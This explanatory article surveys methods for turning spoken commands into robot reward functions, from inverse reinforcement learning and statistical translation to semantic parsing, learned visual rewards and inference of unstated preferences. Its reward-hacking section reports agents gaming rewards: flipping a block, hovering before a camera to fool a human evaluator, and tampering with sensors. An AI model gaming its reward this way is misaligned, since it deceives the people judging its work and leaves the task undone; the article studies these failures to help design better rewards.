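# Turning natural-language commands into reward functions for robots

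## What it means to turn a command into a reward

A person tells a robot what to do in ordinary words, and software translates the command into a reward function, which is a rule that scores each state, step or episode of the robot's activity. A planner or learning algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest score, so the person specifies the goal but not the movements.

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, proposed translating commands into reward functions when existing systems translated English directly into sequences of robot actions. Researchers have since replaced most parts of the method. A large language model may now write the reward function, and a neural network may compute the reward from camera images. The job is still an instance of what *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021),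 a survey of large pretrained models, calls task specification, which means turning a person's description of a task into a quantitative measure of how far the robot has completed it.

### From a sentence to movement

A robot arm with a gripper and a camera faces a cabinet with three closed drawers, one above the other, and someone tells it to "open the middle drawer". The arm's motors accept only numbers, such as a velocity for each joint, many times a second, and the command contains none. The robot also has no built-in connection between "the middle drawer" and one particular wooden front in its camera image, or between "open" and a condition it could check, such as the drawer being at least 20 centimetres out of the cabinet. Making these connections is called grounding. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from the cognitive scientist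 Stevan Harnad, who posed the problem of mapping symbols or words onto what a body senses and does in the physical world.

The standard model for the movement part of the job is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the whole situation at one instant, including the angles of the arm's joints, how far each drawer is open, and whether the gripper holds a handle. An action is what the robot does in one time step. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For example, a pull on the handle usually moves the drawer, but the gripper sometimes slips. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the history before them. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write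 an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, I, R, \gamma)$, where $S$, $A$, $T$ and $R$ are the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, $I$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted more heavily, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted return:

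$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the trajectories the policy can produce, which vary because the gripper may slip on one attempt and hold on the next. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the middle drawer first stands open, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an attempt that succeeds at step 20 has a return of $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82, and one that succeeds at step 60 has a return of about 0.55. An attempt that only opens the top drawer has a return of 0. Maximising $J$ therefore favours policies that open the middle drawer reliably and quickly.

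If the transition probabilities are known, a planner can use them to compute a good policy. Otherwise the robot can learn by reinforcement learning, in which it acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug, with positive rewards for bringing it closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The basic model leaves out the fact that real robots never have direct access to the full state and must estimate it from observations such as camera images.

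### Actions, policy input or reward

Software can translate a command into a fixed sequence of actions instead of a reward: move the gripper forward 40 centimetres, close it, pull back 20. Some commands already describe actions. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes commands that specify movements, like "take three steps to the left", from those that specify a result, like "go to the kitchen". Fixed sequences are fragile, though. If the kitchen cabinet stands a few centimetres to one side, the gripper misses it. In the paper's example, the wind moves an object that a robot is about to pick up. A robot with a stored sequence of actions then needs new instructions, while one with a goal can plan again.

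Many current general-purpose robots instead feed the command directly to the policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images, readings of the robot's joints and the command, and outputs motor commands. *FoveaVLA* (2026) writes this as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, where a network with parameters $\theta$ uses the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$ to produce a chunk $A_t$ of the next $H$ actions. The controller may carry out only the first few before the network computes a new chunk. The instruction stays the same throughout the task, as *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) notes, and only the observation changes. Developers commonly start from a model already trained on images and text, add a component that outputs actions, and train the result to imitate demonstrations, which are recorded executions of tasks. This method doesn't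 require a reward, and the meaning of "open" is encoded somewhere in the network's parameters rather than in a separate place where it could be looked up.

A command turned into a reward serves as a criterion for judging behaviour. Cohen and colleagues use the example "avoid the red room", which can be expressed as a short goal formula, "not in the red room". It can also be expressed as a sequence of moves, such as north, north, west, but that sequence is right for one floor plan and wrong for another.

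In practice, systems mix these uses. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes single-network VLAs from hierarchical ones, in which a planning component first splits a complex task into basic actions. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes two systems that use existing components. SayCan chooses among learned skills by combining a language model's predictions with estimates of each skill's chance of success. In Code as Policies, a language model writes a program that calls the robot's controls. Researchers can also give a policy the command as input and train it by rewarding it whenever it completes the task.

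### Why people choose a reward

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argue for rewards in *From Language to Goals* using the command "go to the fruit bowl". A detector that recognises a fruit bowl in the robot's camera view can serve as the reward function in every house. The route to the bowl differs between houses, so a policy that maps the command to actions has to both interpret the command and navigate unfamiliar rooms. If either ability fails in a new house, the robot fails. Converting the command into a reward separates the two problems, and the robot can then work out how to move in each new house, by planning or by practice.

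The same separation lets a command work on a different robot. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* that any planner can use the reward once the language component has produced it, and that this component transfers to robots with different sets of actions if they share the task representation. A two-fingered gripper and a suction cup open a drawer with different movements, but "the middle drawer is open" is the same condition for both.

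A reward that refers to an object by its label in one room won't work in a new room. Arumugam and colleagues therefore have their language component output a template, or "lifted" reward function. "Take the block to the blue room" becomes a condition on whichever room is blue, and a separate grounding module identifies that room as, say, room 1 in the current building. A template for the drawer would contain "the drawer in the middle", and the module would look up which drawer that is in the current cabinet.

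A reward also lets a robot practice. A robot that only imitates needs demonstrations, and Rudner and Toner (2021) note in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this limits it to what people can show. With a reward for opening the drawer, the robot can improve by trial and error without a teacher, and it may learn to open a stiff drawer in a way no demonstrator has.

Fu and colleagues' argument about new rooms is weaker now than when they made it. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a VLA that cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. That data includes recordings from other robots and material from the web. Policies can therefore carry over to new rooms too, given enough varied data, although Cohen and colleagues list collecting that data among the main difficulties of the approach. A reward still offers an explicit criterion that people can test separately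 from the robot's movements and that the robot can practise against.

### What a reward costs

Finding behavior that earns the reward takes computation or, on a real robot, takes time and causes wear. Arumugam and colleagues warn that a planner working with the smallest movements may search the whole space of states before it finds the goal, so they split the task into a hierarchy of smaller ones. Learning by trial and error takes many attempts, some of which may damage the cabinet. Fu and colleagues accept that a ready-made policy may be preferable when limited time or safety concerns rule out training in the new environment.

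Rewards also fit some commands badly. The command "go up three, then down two" specifies only movements, and Karamcheti and colleagues point out that defining a separate reward function for every possible sequence of moves soon becomes unmanageable. A more serious problem is that the search will exploit any errors in the reward.

### Forms of reward

The simplest reward for "open the middle drawer" tests the end state and gives 1 if the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. A reward can also be program code, which might combine the distance from the gripper to the handle with the distance the drawer has travelled. A finite automaton can track the robot's stage in the task and give reward for transitions between stages when the order of events matters, as in "open the middle drawer, then close it". A visual reward model scores camera images against the text of the command, so nobody has to write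 a test for "open".

### Where the meaning can get lost

Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective built into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In their example, a robot should ideally move a mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. The built-in objective might encourage distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. The finished robot's behaviour may match neither the ideal nor the objective. These three specifications leave two gaps where a mismatch can arise. Starting from a sentence adds a third, and relying on sensors adds a fourth.

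The words of a command don't fully express what the speaker wants. Someone who says "open the middle drawer" may want a spoon, and presumably does not want the drawer to end up on the floor or the vase on top of the cabinet to break. None of this is in the command, so even a perfect translation into a reward function would leave it out.

The translation from words to reward can be wrong or incomplete. The software may pick the wrong drawer, or count a drawer as open at one centimetre. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The learning agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top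 of the blue block, conditions a person would hardly think to mention.

A correctly written reward can still be computed from wrong sensor readings. The robot only estimates the drawer's position, and its own arm may hide the drawer at a critical moment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task with a human evaluator, in which the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

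The search for behaviour that maximises the reward can also go wrong. It may stop early, at a clumsy policy, or settle on a wrong goal that happened to earn full reward in training. DeepMind (2022) calls the second problem goal misgeneralisation and stresses that it can occur even when the specification is correct. If the middle drawer of every training cabinet was 60 centimetres from the floor, a robot could learn to open whatever drawer is at that height, which in a taller cabinet may be the bottom one. The search may also find a way to score highly that the designers did not foresee.

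The same failure can have different causes. If the robot opens the top drawer instead of the middle one, the speaker may have said the wrong word, the translation may have tied "middle" to the wrong object, the vision software may have mistaken one drawer for another, or the policy may have learned the drawer's height instead of its position in the row. Watching the robot does not reveal the cause, and each cause needs a very different fix.

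### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the designers intended. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains that the reward used in a system is often only a proxy for a true reward that reflects the designer's intent. A hacking policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

This can easily happen. Suppose a designer tries to help the robot by adding a reward of 0.1 for every step in which the gripper touches the middle drawer's handle. Opening the drawer still gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that opens the drawer at step 20 has a return below 3, even if it touched the handle from the start. A robot that holds the handle forever and never pulls has a return of up to $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, so the best policy under this reward leaves the drawer shut.

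Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. Two reward functions, under which policies have the values $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a change for the better by one measure is a change for the worse by the other. Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms gains on the proxy while losing on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable: it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner's ranking is the reverse.

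Unhackability is a strict standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as an instruction. More useful unhackable pairs do exist for any finite set of policies. Two rewards also count as hackable if switching between any two policies in the set would raise one reward and lower the other, even if training never makes that switch. The theorem is a good reason to test a reward before trusting it, but it does not show that a particular reward will fail.

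Some hacks, such as holding the handle, satisfy the reward as written. Dharna and colleagues distinguish these from cases in which an agent gets past limits of its training environment that the developers thought were secure. Skalse and colleagues also treat reward tampering as a special case of hacking, in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor. In the kitchen, the robot could nudge the camera until a different drawer, already open, appears in the middle of the picture. A robot that pulls the right handle but fails to open the drawer is not hacking the reward. The robot that learned to choose a drawer by its height is not hacking either, because its reward was correct and it earns none in the taller cabinet.

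A reward that works well with one learning algorithm can fail with a better one. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the intended behaviour.

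## Learning what command words mean from demonstrations

MacGlashan and colleagues' system starts with no knowledge of English. It learns from commands paired with demonstrations. The pairs don't include the reward function that each command stands for, so the system has to infer the reward from the demonstration and then work out which words go with which parts of it. Researchers call this weak supervision. A year earlier, in *Translating English to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) had described a model of tasks for this purpose and combined it with two language models, which they tested on commands from a user study.

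### Objects, propositions and tasks

To link words to the world, the system uses an object-oriented Markov decision process (MDP), in which a state is a list of objects. Each object belongs to a class, which determines which attributes it has. A kitchen would have a drawer class, with attributes for a drawer's place in the row and how far it is pulled out. Propositional functions, such as isOpen(d) or isMiddle(d) for a drawer d, test these objects and return true or false.

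The researchers' test world, Cleanup World, is a floor plan of coloured rooms in which a simulated robot moves north, south, east or west and pushes objects by moving into them. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014), in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, explain how tasks work there. A designer supplies a short list of lifted tasks, which are reward functions with blanks in them. The one for taking an object to a room is

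$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if blockInRoom}(?o, ?r) \text{ holds in } s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action, $?o$ can be any movable object ("block" covers chairs and bags too) and $?r$ any room. A grounded task fills in the blanks. On a floor with two chairs and three rooms there are six ways to do so, and the command has to pick one. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" does this by adding what the paper calls binding constraints, isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r). For "open the middle drawer" the lifted task would be isOpen(?d) and the constraint isMiddle(?d).

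Programmers supply much of a command word's meaning before any training. For example, a programmer writes the test for isRed, and the robot learns only that people say "red" when this test is true. It cannot learn a task the designer did not list.

### Inferring the task from a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), a thesis that applies IRL to the same kind of commands, points out that infinitely many reward functions can explain any given behaviour. Some are useless, such as a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. The designer's list avoids this problem by limiting the number of candidates, and the software can compute how probable the demonstration would be under each.

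Vroman does this by assuming that the demonstrator usually, but not always, takes the best action. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under that reward.

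Suppose a robot crosses the house to fetch a block and then carries it into the red room. The candidates are "block in red room" and "robot in red room", and before the demonstration they are equally probable. If the first is the goal, every step makes sense, and the likelihood is, say, 0.20. If the second is the goal, the trip to fetch the block was a waste of time, and the likelihood is only 0.01. Bayes' rule then gives

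$$P(\text{block in red room} \mid \text{demonstration}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.95$$

Now suppose the robot is already holding the block when the demonstration begins, and walks straight into the red room. Both conditions become true at the same step and the same path is best for both, so the two likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.5. Repeating the demonstration would not help, because each repetition multiplies both likelihoods by the same number. If the software settles on "robot in red room", the mistake shows up later, when the block is in another room and the robot is told to take it to the red room. The robot goes there without the block and still receives its full reward.

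A demonstration of opening a cabinet's middle drawer can be ambiguous in the same way. If that drawer is also the only one with a brass handle, the demonstration fits "open the drawer with the brass handle" as well as it fits "open the middle drawer."

A careful teacher can avoid such ties. Ordinary IRL assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, whereas *Showing versus Doing* models demonstrations as a way to communicate the reward function to an observer. A teacher trying to communicate it would leave the block at the far end of the house before starting, even though that makes the demonstration longer.

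### Linking words to symbols

Vroman's simplest language model ignores word order and learns how often each word occurs in the commands for each reward function. She trained it on six sentences for two tasks: taking a star-shaped toy to the green room and just going there. It handled "Go to green room" correctly, but it rated "Go with the star to green" about 25 times more probable under the reward for just going than under the reward for taking the star, so the simulated robot left the star behind. Vroman blames the weight the model gives to the frequency of words such as "go".

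Another weakness is that the word counts belong to a whole reward function, so learning "green" for one task does nothing for the next. The system with reward functions built from propositions can share words between tasks, because it treats the task as a sentence in a foreign language. The software writes the lifted task and its constraints as a string of symbols. For the yellow chair and the red room the string is "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room". IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s, then gives the probability of an English command $e$ with $k$ words, given a string $m$ with $n$ symbols:

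$$\Pr(e \mid m) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Pr(j \mid i, n, k)\, \Pr(e_i \mid m_j)$$

The last factor is a translation probability, such as the chance that isRed produces the word "red". The factor before it is an alignment probability, the chance that the word in position $i$ corresponds to the symbol in position $j$.

Training has to find both sets of probabilities without knowing which word belongs to which symbol. It uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the links between words and symbols from the current probabilities and re-estimating the probabilities from those links. If one command mentions a blue chair and another a blue room, "blue" and isBlue appear together in both, while "chair" appears in only one. Over enough commands, these patterns distinguish the correct pairs from the others.

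IRL supplies the symbol strings for this training. The training data pairs each command with every task that might explain its demonstration, and weights each pair by the task's probability. When the robot fetches the block first, nearly all the weight goes to the string with blockInRoom. The tied demonstration puts half its weight on the wrong string, so the model partly associates "take" and "block" with agentInRoom, the proposition for going to a room. Training on other commands may correct this if the model has already learned from them that "block" goes with blockInRoom.

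For a new command $e$ in a starting state $s$, the probability of each grounded task $t$ is

$$\Pr(t \mid e, s) \propto \sum_{l} \Pr(l \mid s)\, \Pr(t \mid s, l) \sum_{c} \Pr(c \mid s, l, t)\, \Pr(e \mid l, c)$$

where $l$ runs over the lifted tasks and $c$ over the binding constraints that are true of the objects in $t$. The final factor comes from the translation model. A constraint such as isYellow(?o) can count towards the yellow chair but not the blue one, and in this way the words select the object. The robot takes the most probable task and passes its reward function to a planner.

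The documentation for jmacglashan's published code, *commandsToTasks*, gives an accuracy of about 85% for IBM Model 2 on commands that the researchers collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The model was trained on these same commands, so its accuracy on new ones was probably lower. The 2015 paper also reports that the learned model worked in new environments and on a robot whose set of actions differed from the one in training. A reward that specifies no movements should transfer this way, as long as the new robot can evaluate the same propositions.

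### Reward and punishment from a trainer

Demonstrating a task on a real robot often means steering it by remote control, which takes time and skill. In the 2014 work on reward and punishment, a trainer instead gives the robot a command, watches it try, and rewards or punishes individual actions. The robot starts with the task to which it assigns the highest probability. Each response from the trainer changes the probabilities, and if another task becomes more probable, the robot switches to it mid-attempt.

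The calculation allows for trainers who make mistakes or don't respond. In the experiment, the researchers assumed that the trainer would misjudge an action 10% of the time and stay silent 70% of the time. A correct action then earns a reward with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and an incorrect one with probability $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. Each reward therefore multiplies by nine the odds of a task for which the action was correct over one for which it was incorrect. If the two tasks start out equally likely, one reward raises the probability of the first to 0.90, and a second raises it to about 0.99. Rewarding a step that is correct for both tasks doesn't help the robot distinguish them. For example, a reward for walking towards the red room would not change the odds between "robot in red room" and "block in red room".

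In a very small test, one of the researchers trained a simulated robot with seven commands. Four named a room to go to and three named an object to move. The robot interpreted four of the seven correctly before any feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, and in the other three there was only one object the robot could have moved. They report that it later interpreted new commands in several environments, but a trainer who knows how the algorithm works is likely to choose more helpful examples than a customer would.

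### Building the reward from the grammar of the sentence

A command like "go to the room that the block is in" contains one description inside another, which a string of symbols represents poorly. Classifying commands into a fixed set of reward functions, as Arumugam and colleagues do, also provides no way to build new combinations. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Rhee and colleagues, 2017) uses a semantic parser, which builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues then extended the work under the same title.

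In their system each word has a small function as its meaning. "Red" tests whether an object is red, "chair" tests whether it is a chair, and "red chair" requires both. "The" searches the starting state for an object that passes the test, and "biggest" picks the largest object that does. A grammar determines how the pieces combine, so "go to the red chair" becomes

$$\text{near}(\text{the}(\lambda x.\,\text{agent}(x)),\ \text{the}(\lambda y.\,\text{red}(y) \wedge \text{chair}(y)))$$

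where $\lambda y$ marks $y$ as the blank to fill. The reward is 1 in states where the whole expression is true.

The training data consists of commands, each with pairs of states from before and after. During training, an interpretation of a command is accepted if it is false in the before state and true in the after state of every pair. This check doesn't require running a planner. On 50 training commands, a version that planned 10 steps ahead for every candidate interpretation took more than six hours. The method without planning was orders of magnitude faster and gave slightly better results.

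But the shortcut also discards evidence from the robot's path. When the robot fetched the block from across the house, its detour showed that the block mattered. The start and end states don't include the detour, so "robot in red room" passes the test as well as "block in red room" does. The same problem arose in the 2017 version when a red chair was in a red room. The intended meaning was "near the red chair", but "in the red room" also passed. Williams and colleagues suspected that such cases contributed to the parser's confusion of "near" with "in".

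To fix this, they showed several different layouts for each command. The parser's F1 score, which combines the share of its interpretations that are right with the share of all commands that it gets right, rose from 0.71 with one before-and-after pair per command to 0.75 with two and 0.82 with three. The extra layouts evidently helped, because putting a chair in a different room each time rules out the wrong reading.

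Bad commands also hurt performance. The 2,211 commands for 23 tasks came from Mechanical Turk, and some workers had apparently looked at only the first of the three pairs of pictures. Removing 174 wrong or misleading commands raised the best score from 0.64 to 0.82, though part of that gain came from removing faulty commands from the test set, which made the test easier. Vroman's Mechanical Turk data was worse, with about a third of the instructions badly malformed or inappropriate.

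Williams and colleagues also tried the parser on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, using motion capture to track the robot and a block. After training on six sentences for "go to the green room" and "move next to the block", the robot correctly carried out "go to the blue room", a command that was not in the training data. The researchers had put "blue" and its symbol in the parser's starting vocabulary, so the robot had learned how to use a colour word in a command, but not what "blue" meant.

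In another trial, the researchers told the robot to "get to the right of the block", expecting it to drive round. The planner found that pushing the block aside was quicker, and the robot ended up on the right of it. The parse correctly captured the stated goal, but people who give this command also assume that the block will stay where it is, and the reward did not include that condition.

### Learning the reward from images

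All these systems need someone to write the propositions. Fu and colleagues removed that requirement with a neural network that takes the command and the robot's view and outputs a reward. They trained it by IRL from demonstrations and called the method language-conditioned reward learning. In experiments with realistic visual environments, the learned rewards transferred to new tasks and environments, while policies trained directly from language performed poorly.

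Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a reward network to distinguish examples of finished tasks from the states that the current policy reached. The policy learned from the network's rewards at the same time. In a simple grid world, the policy could adapt to changes in the environment without new expert examples.

Both results support the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, but the comparison is uneven. With a reward, the robot can practise in the new house before it is tested, whereas the policy has to succeed with what it learned elsewhere. Some of the advantage may come from the practice. The policy could practise too, but it would need a reward to score its attempts. The experiments show that a learned reward lets a robot keep learning in a place where nobody has given a demonstration. They don't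 show that a network recognises a fruit bowl in an unfamiliar kitchen any better when it outputs a reward than when it outputs a movement.

The claim holds only to the extent that this recognition is accurate. A policy that mistakes a vase for a fruit bowl sends the robot to the wrong place, but a reward network that makes the same mistake rewards every visit to the vase, so practice teaches the robot to go there reliably. The hand-written propositions of the earlier systems are less prone to this error as long as the sensors work, though they cover far fewer commands. Now that policies such as π0.5 cope with unfamiliar homes, the case for a learned reward is strongest where the robot can practise safely and the new place differs a lot from the old ones.

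### When demonstrations are still worth the trouble

Few developers would now teach a robot the word "red" from demonstrations, because pretrained language models already connect common words with their usual meanings. The older method needs a hand-made list of tasks and must solve a planning problem for each candidate task before it can judge a demonstration. The *commandsToTasks* documentation describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as often the slowest part of the experiments.

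It still suits a robot with a few dozen tasks and dependable sensors, for instance in a warehouse or laboratory, where people want to read the reward before the robot acts on it. The probabilities are also useful because a robot that finds two tasks tied at 0.5 can ask which one the speaker meant.

Demonstrations also help with words whose meaning is specific to one household. Suppose the owner says "open the good drawer". A language model can't determine which drawer that is, and might give the top one a probability of 0.7 and the middle one 0.3. The owner then opens the middle drawer, an action with a likelihood of 0.20 if that is the good drawer and 0.01 if the top one is. By Bayes' rule, this single demonstration raises the probability that the middle drawer is the good one from 0.3 to about 0.90.

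## Working out what the speaker left unsaid

When a speaker leaves something out, the wording of the command usually doesn't show it. Someone who asks a robot for coffee doesn't add that it should keep the cup upright and away from the laptop, or that it shouldn't break the vase in the hallway. "Open the good drawer" is an exception, because the odd word "good" lets the robot tell that it lacks information.

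A command is ambiguous if its words have more than one reading, such as "open the drawer" when the cabinet has three drawers. An omission is a condition that the speaker never mentions, such as keeping the coffee away from the laptop. Context is the situation that explains why the speaker is giving the command now. Someone who has just put three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" wants three of each, without giving the number.

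A remedy for one of these gaps may not help with another. Asking "which drawer?" resolves an ambiguity, but it won't prompt the person to mention the laptop. The robot can infer the missing part from other evidence, ask about it, or act and let the person correct its behavior.

### What the choice of words reveals

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies flight booking, where a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and the software should learn what the same user will want next time. If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, choosing it fits a liking for JetBlue and a liking for expensive flights equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as MacGlashan and colleagues used it, would not distinguish the two, because it takes its evidence about the reward only from the action. But the user's wording is also evidence about the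 reward, since they said "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight".

The model assumes that speakers choose their words for two purposes, to get the right flight now and to describe what they like in general:

$$p(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here $u$ is the sentence, $\theta$ the user's preferences, $M$ the set of flights on offer, and $\alpha$ the share of the speaker's attention that goes to the present choice. Suppose the user is equally likely to be a JetBlue lover or a lover of expensive flights. Either would say "the JetBlue flight" to pick out this flight with probability 0.3. To describe their general tastes, a JetBlue lover would use those words with probability 0.4, and a lover of expensive flights with probability 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weighted averages are 0.35 and 0.16,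 so the probability that the user likes JetBlue rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. With $\alpha = 1$, it would stay at 0.5.

To test this, the researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers made-up preferences over eight features of flights and had them describe the flight they wanted to a partner. The software then had to predict the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets. It was right 59.1% of the time, against 52.8% when it learned only from the chosen flights, 57.8% when it treated the words only as a description of preferences, and 33% for guessing. Most of the gain over learning from the chosen flights alone therefore came from the words. The chosen flights became more useful over several rounds, because users kept mentioning the same few strong preferences while each new choice gave information about all eight features.

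A sentence like "i like the cheap jetblue flight" is still hard to interpret. The user may like JetBlue, or may need the name only to pick out one flight. The same ambiguity arises when someone asks a household robot for "the blue mug".

### Reading a command alongside the speaker's actions

People often give commands in the middle of doing something. A person who walks towards the cabinet with an armful of clean cutlery and says "can you get the drawer?" means the cutlery drawer. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses a person's actions as well as their words to work out what they mean.

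For each possible goal $g$, the assistant computes a joint plan $\pi$ in which the person and the robot both do their part. It then checks how well the plan explains what the person has done and said. In simplified form,

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \propto P(g)\, P(\pi \mid g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $u_t$ is what they say, if anything. A language model estimates how likely a person with that plan would be to use those words. The calculation leaves out the robot's own actions. If the robot counted its own standing still as part of the joint plan, it would conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

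In one of the test puzzles, coloured keys open doors of the same colour, and gems lie behind the doors. When a player asks for a red key and there are three, the assistant infers from the player's movements which gem they are after, and so which key they need. Another player asks for one red key when the route to the gem has two red doors, and the assistant fetches two keys. It can fill in this omission because the plan would fail without the extra key. It would not learn to avoid breaking a vase this way, since a plan that breaks the vase still reaches the gem.

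Across 30 such puzzles, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 when it had only the words and 0.31 when it had only the actions. The 100 people who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. On 25 problems in a simulated household, the assistant averaged 0.63, compared with 0.37 when it had only the words. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that takes images and text, scored 0.29 on the puzzles, but it saw only the last frame of each animation, and its score is weak evidence of how current models would do.

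The assistant can also act sensibly while still unsure of the goal by picking the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals it considers possible. When it was asked to unlock "the red door" and there were two, it chose the door that gives access to both gems the player might want.

All this depends on a short list of possible goals, because the software considers every one. The puzzles had four gems, and the household had 6 to 12 tasks. The helpfulness tests also used a simulated partner who followed the kind of joint plan the assistant assumes, whereas a real person may change their mind partway through a task.

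### Evidence already in the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before the robot arrives, so the state of the room is evidence of what they want. In the paper's example, Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

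Their algorithm looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make the present state $s_0$ most probable, by adding up all the past sequences of events $\tau$ that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would have broken it by now with probability 0.6, and someone who does care with probability 0.02. An intact vase is then about 2.5 times as likely if Alice cares (0.98/0.40). A carpet provides almost no evidence of whether she cares about it, because it looks the same whether or not she has walked on it.

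The robot adds the inferred preferences to the reward from the command, with a weight $\lambda$ on the command. The inferred preferences tend to favour leaving everything alone, because the algorithm assumes that Alice was aiming for the present state, which in the kitchen includes three closed drawers. If $\lambda$ is too small, the robot leaves the middle drawer shut.

A simpler safeguard is to penalise every change the robot makes. This works just as well in the room with the vase, but it fails when a toy train is running round the room, because the robot immediately breaks the train to stop its position from changing. In another test, the train needs a new battery to keep running, and the command mentions only the purple door. The penalty discourages the robot from using up a battery. Shah and colleagues' robot sees a running train and a missing battery, infers that Alice wants the train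 to run, and replaces the battery when needed.

But their robot fails when the vase is far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the ratio is 1 and the robot walks into it. The robot with the simple penalty avoids it. Inferring preferences from the room is therefore weakest for objects that only the robot is likely to hit, such as a vase on a high shelf within reach of a long arm.

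The method also needs an exact model of how the world changes and a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a follow-up, reports that adding up all possible pasts is feasible in small grid worlds, and uses learned features to attempt more complex tasks.

### Combining a command with a demonstration

A demonstration often shows a condition that the command omits, but it also shows many irrelevant details. If a person guides a robot's arm around a laptop, the robot might infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or move in curves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses one language model to complete the command and another to pick out which parts of the scene matter.

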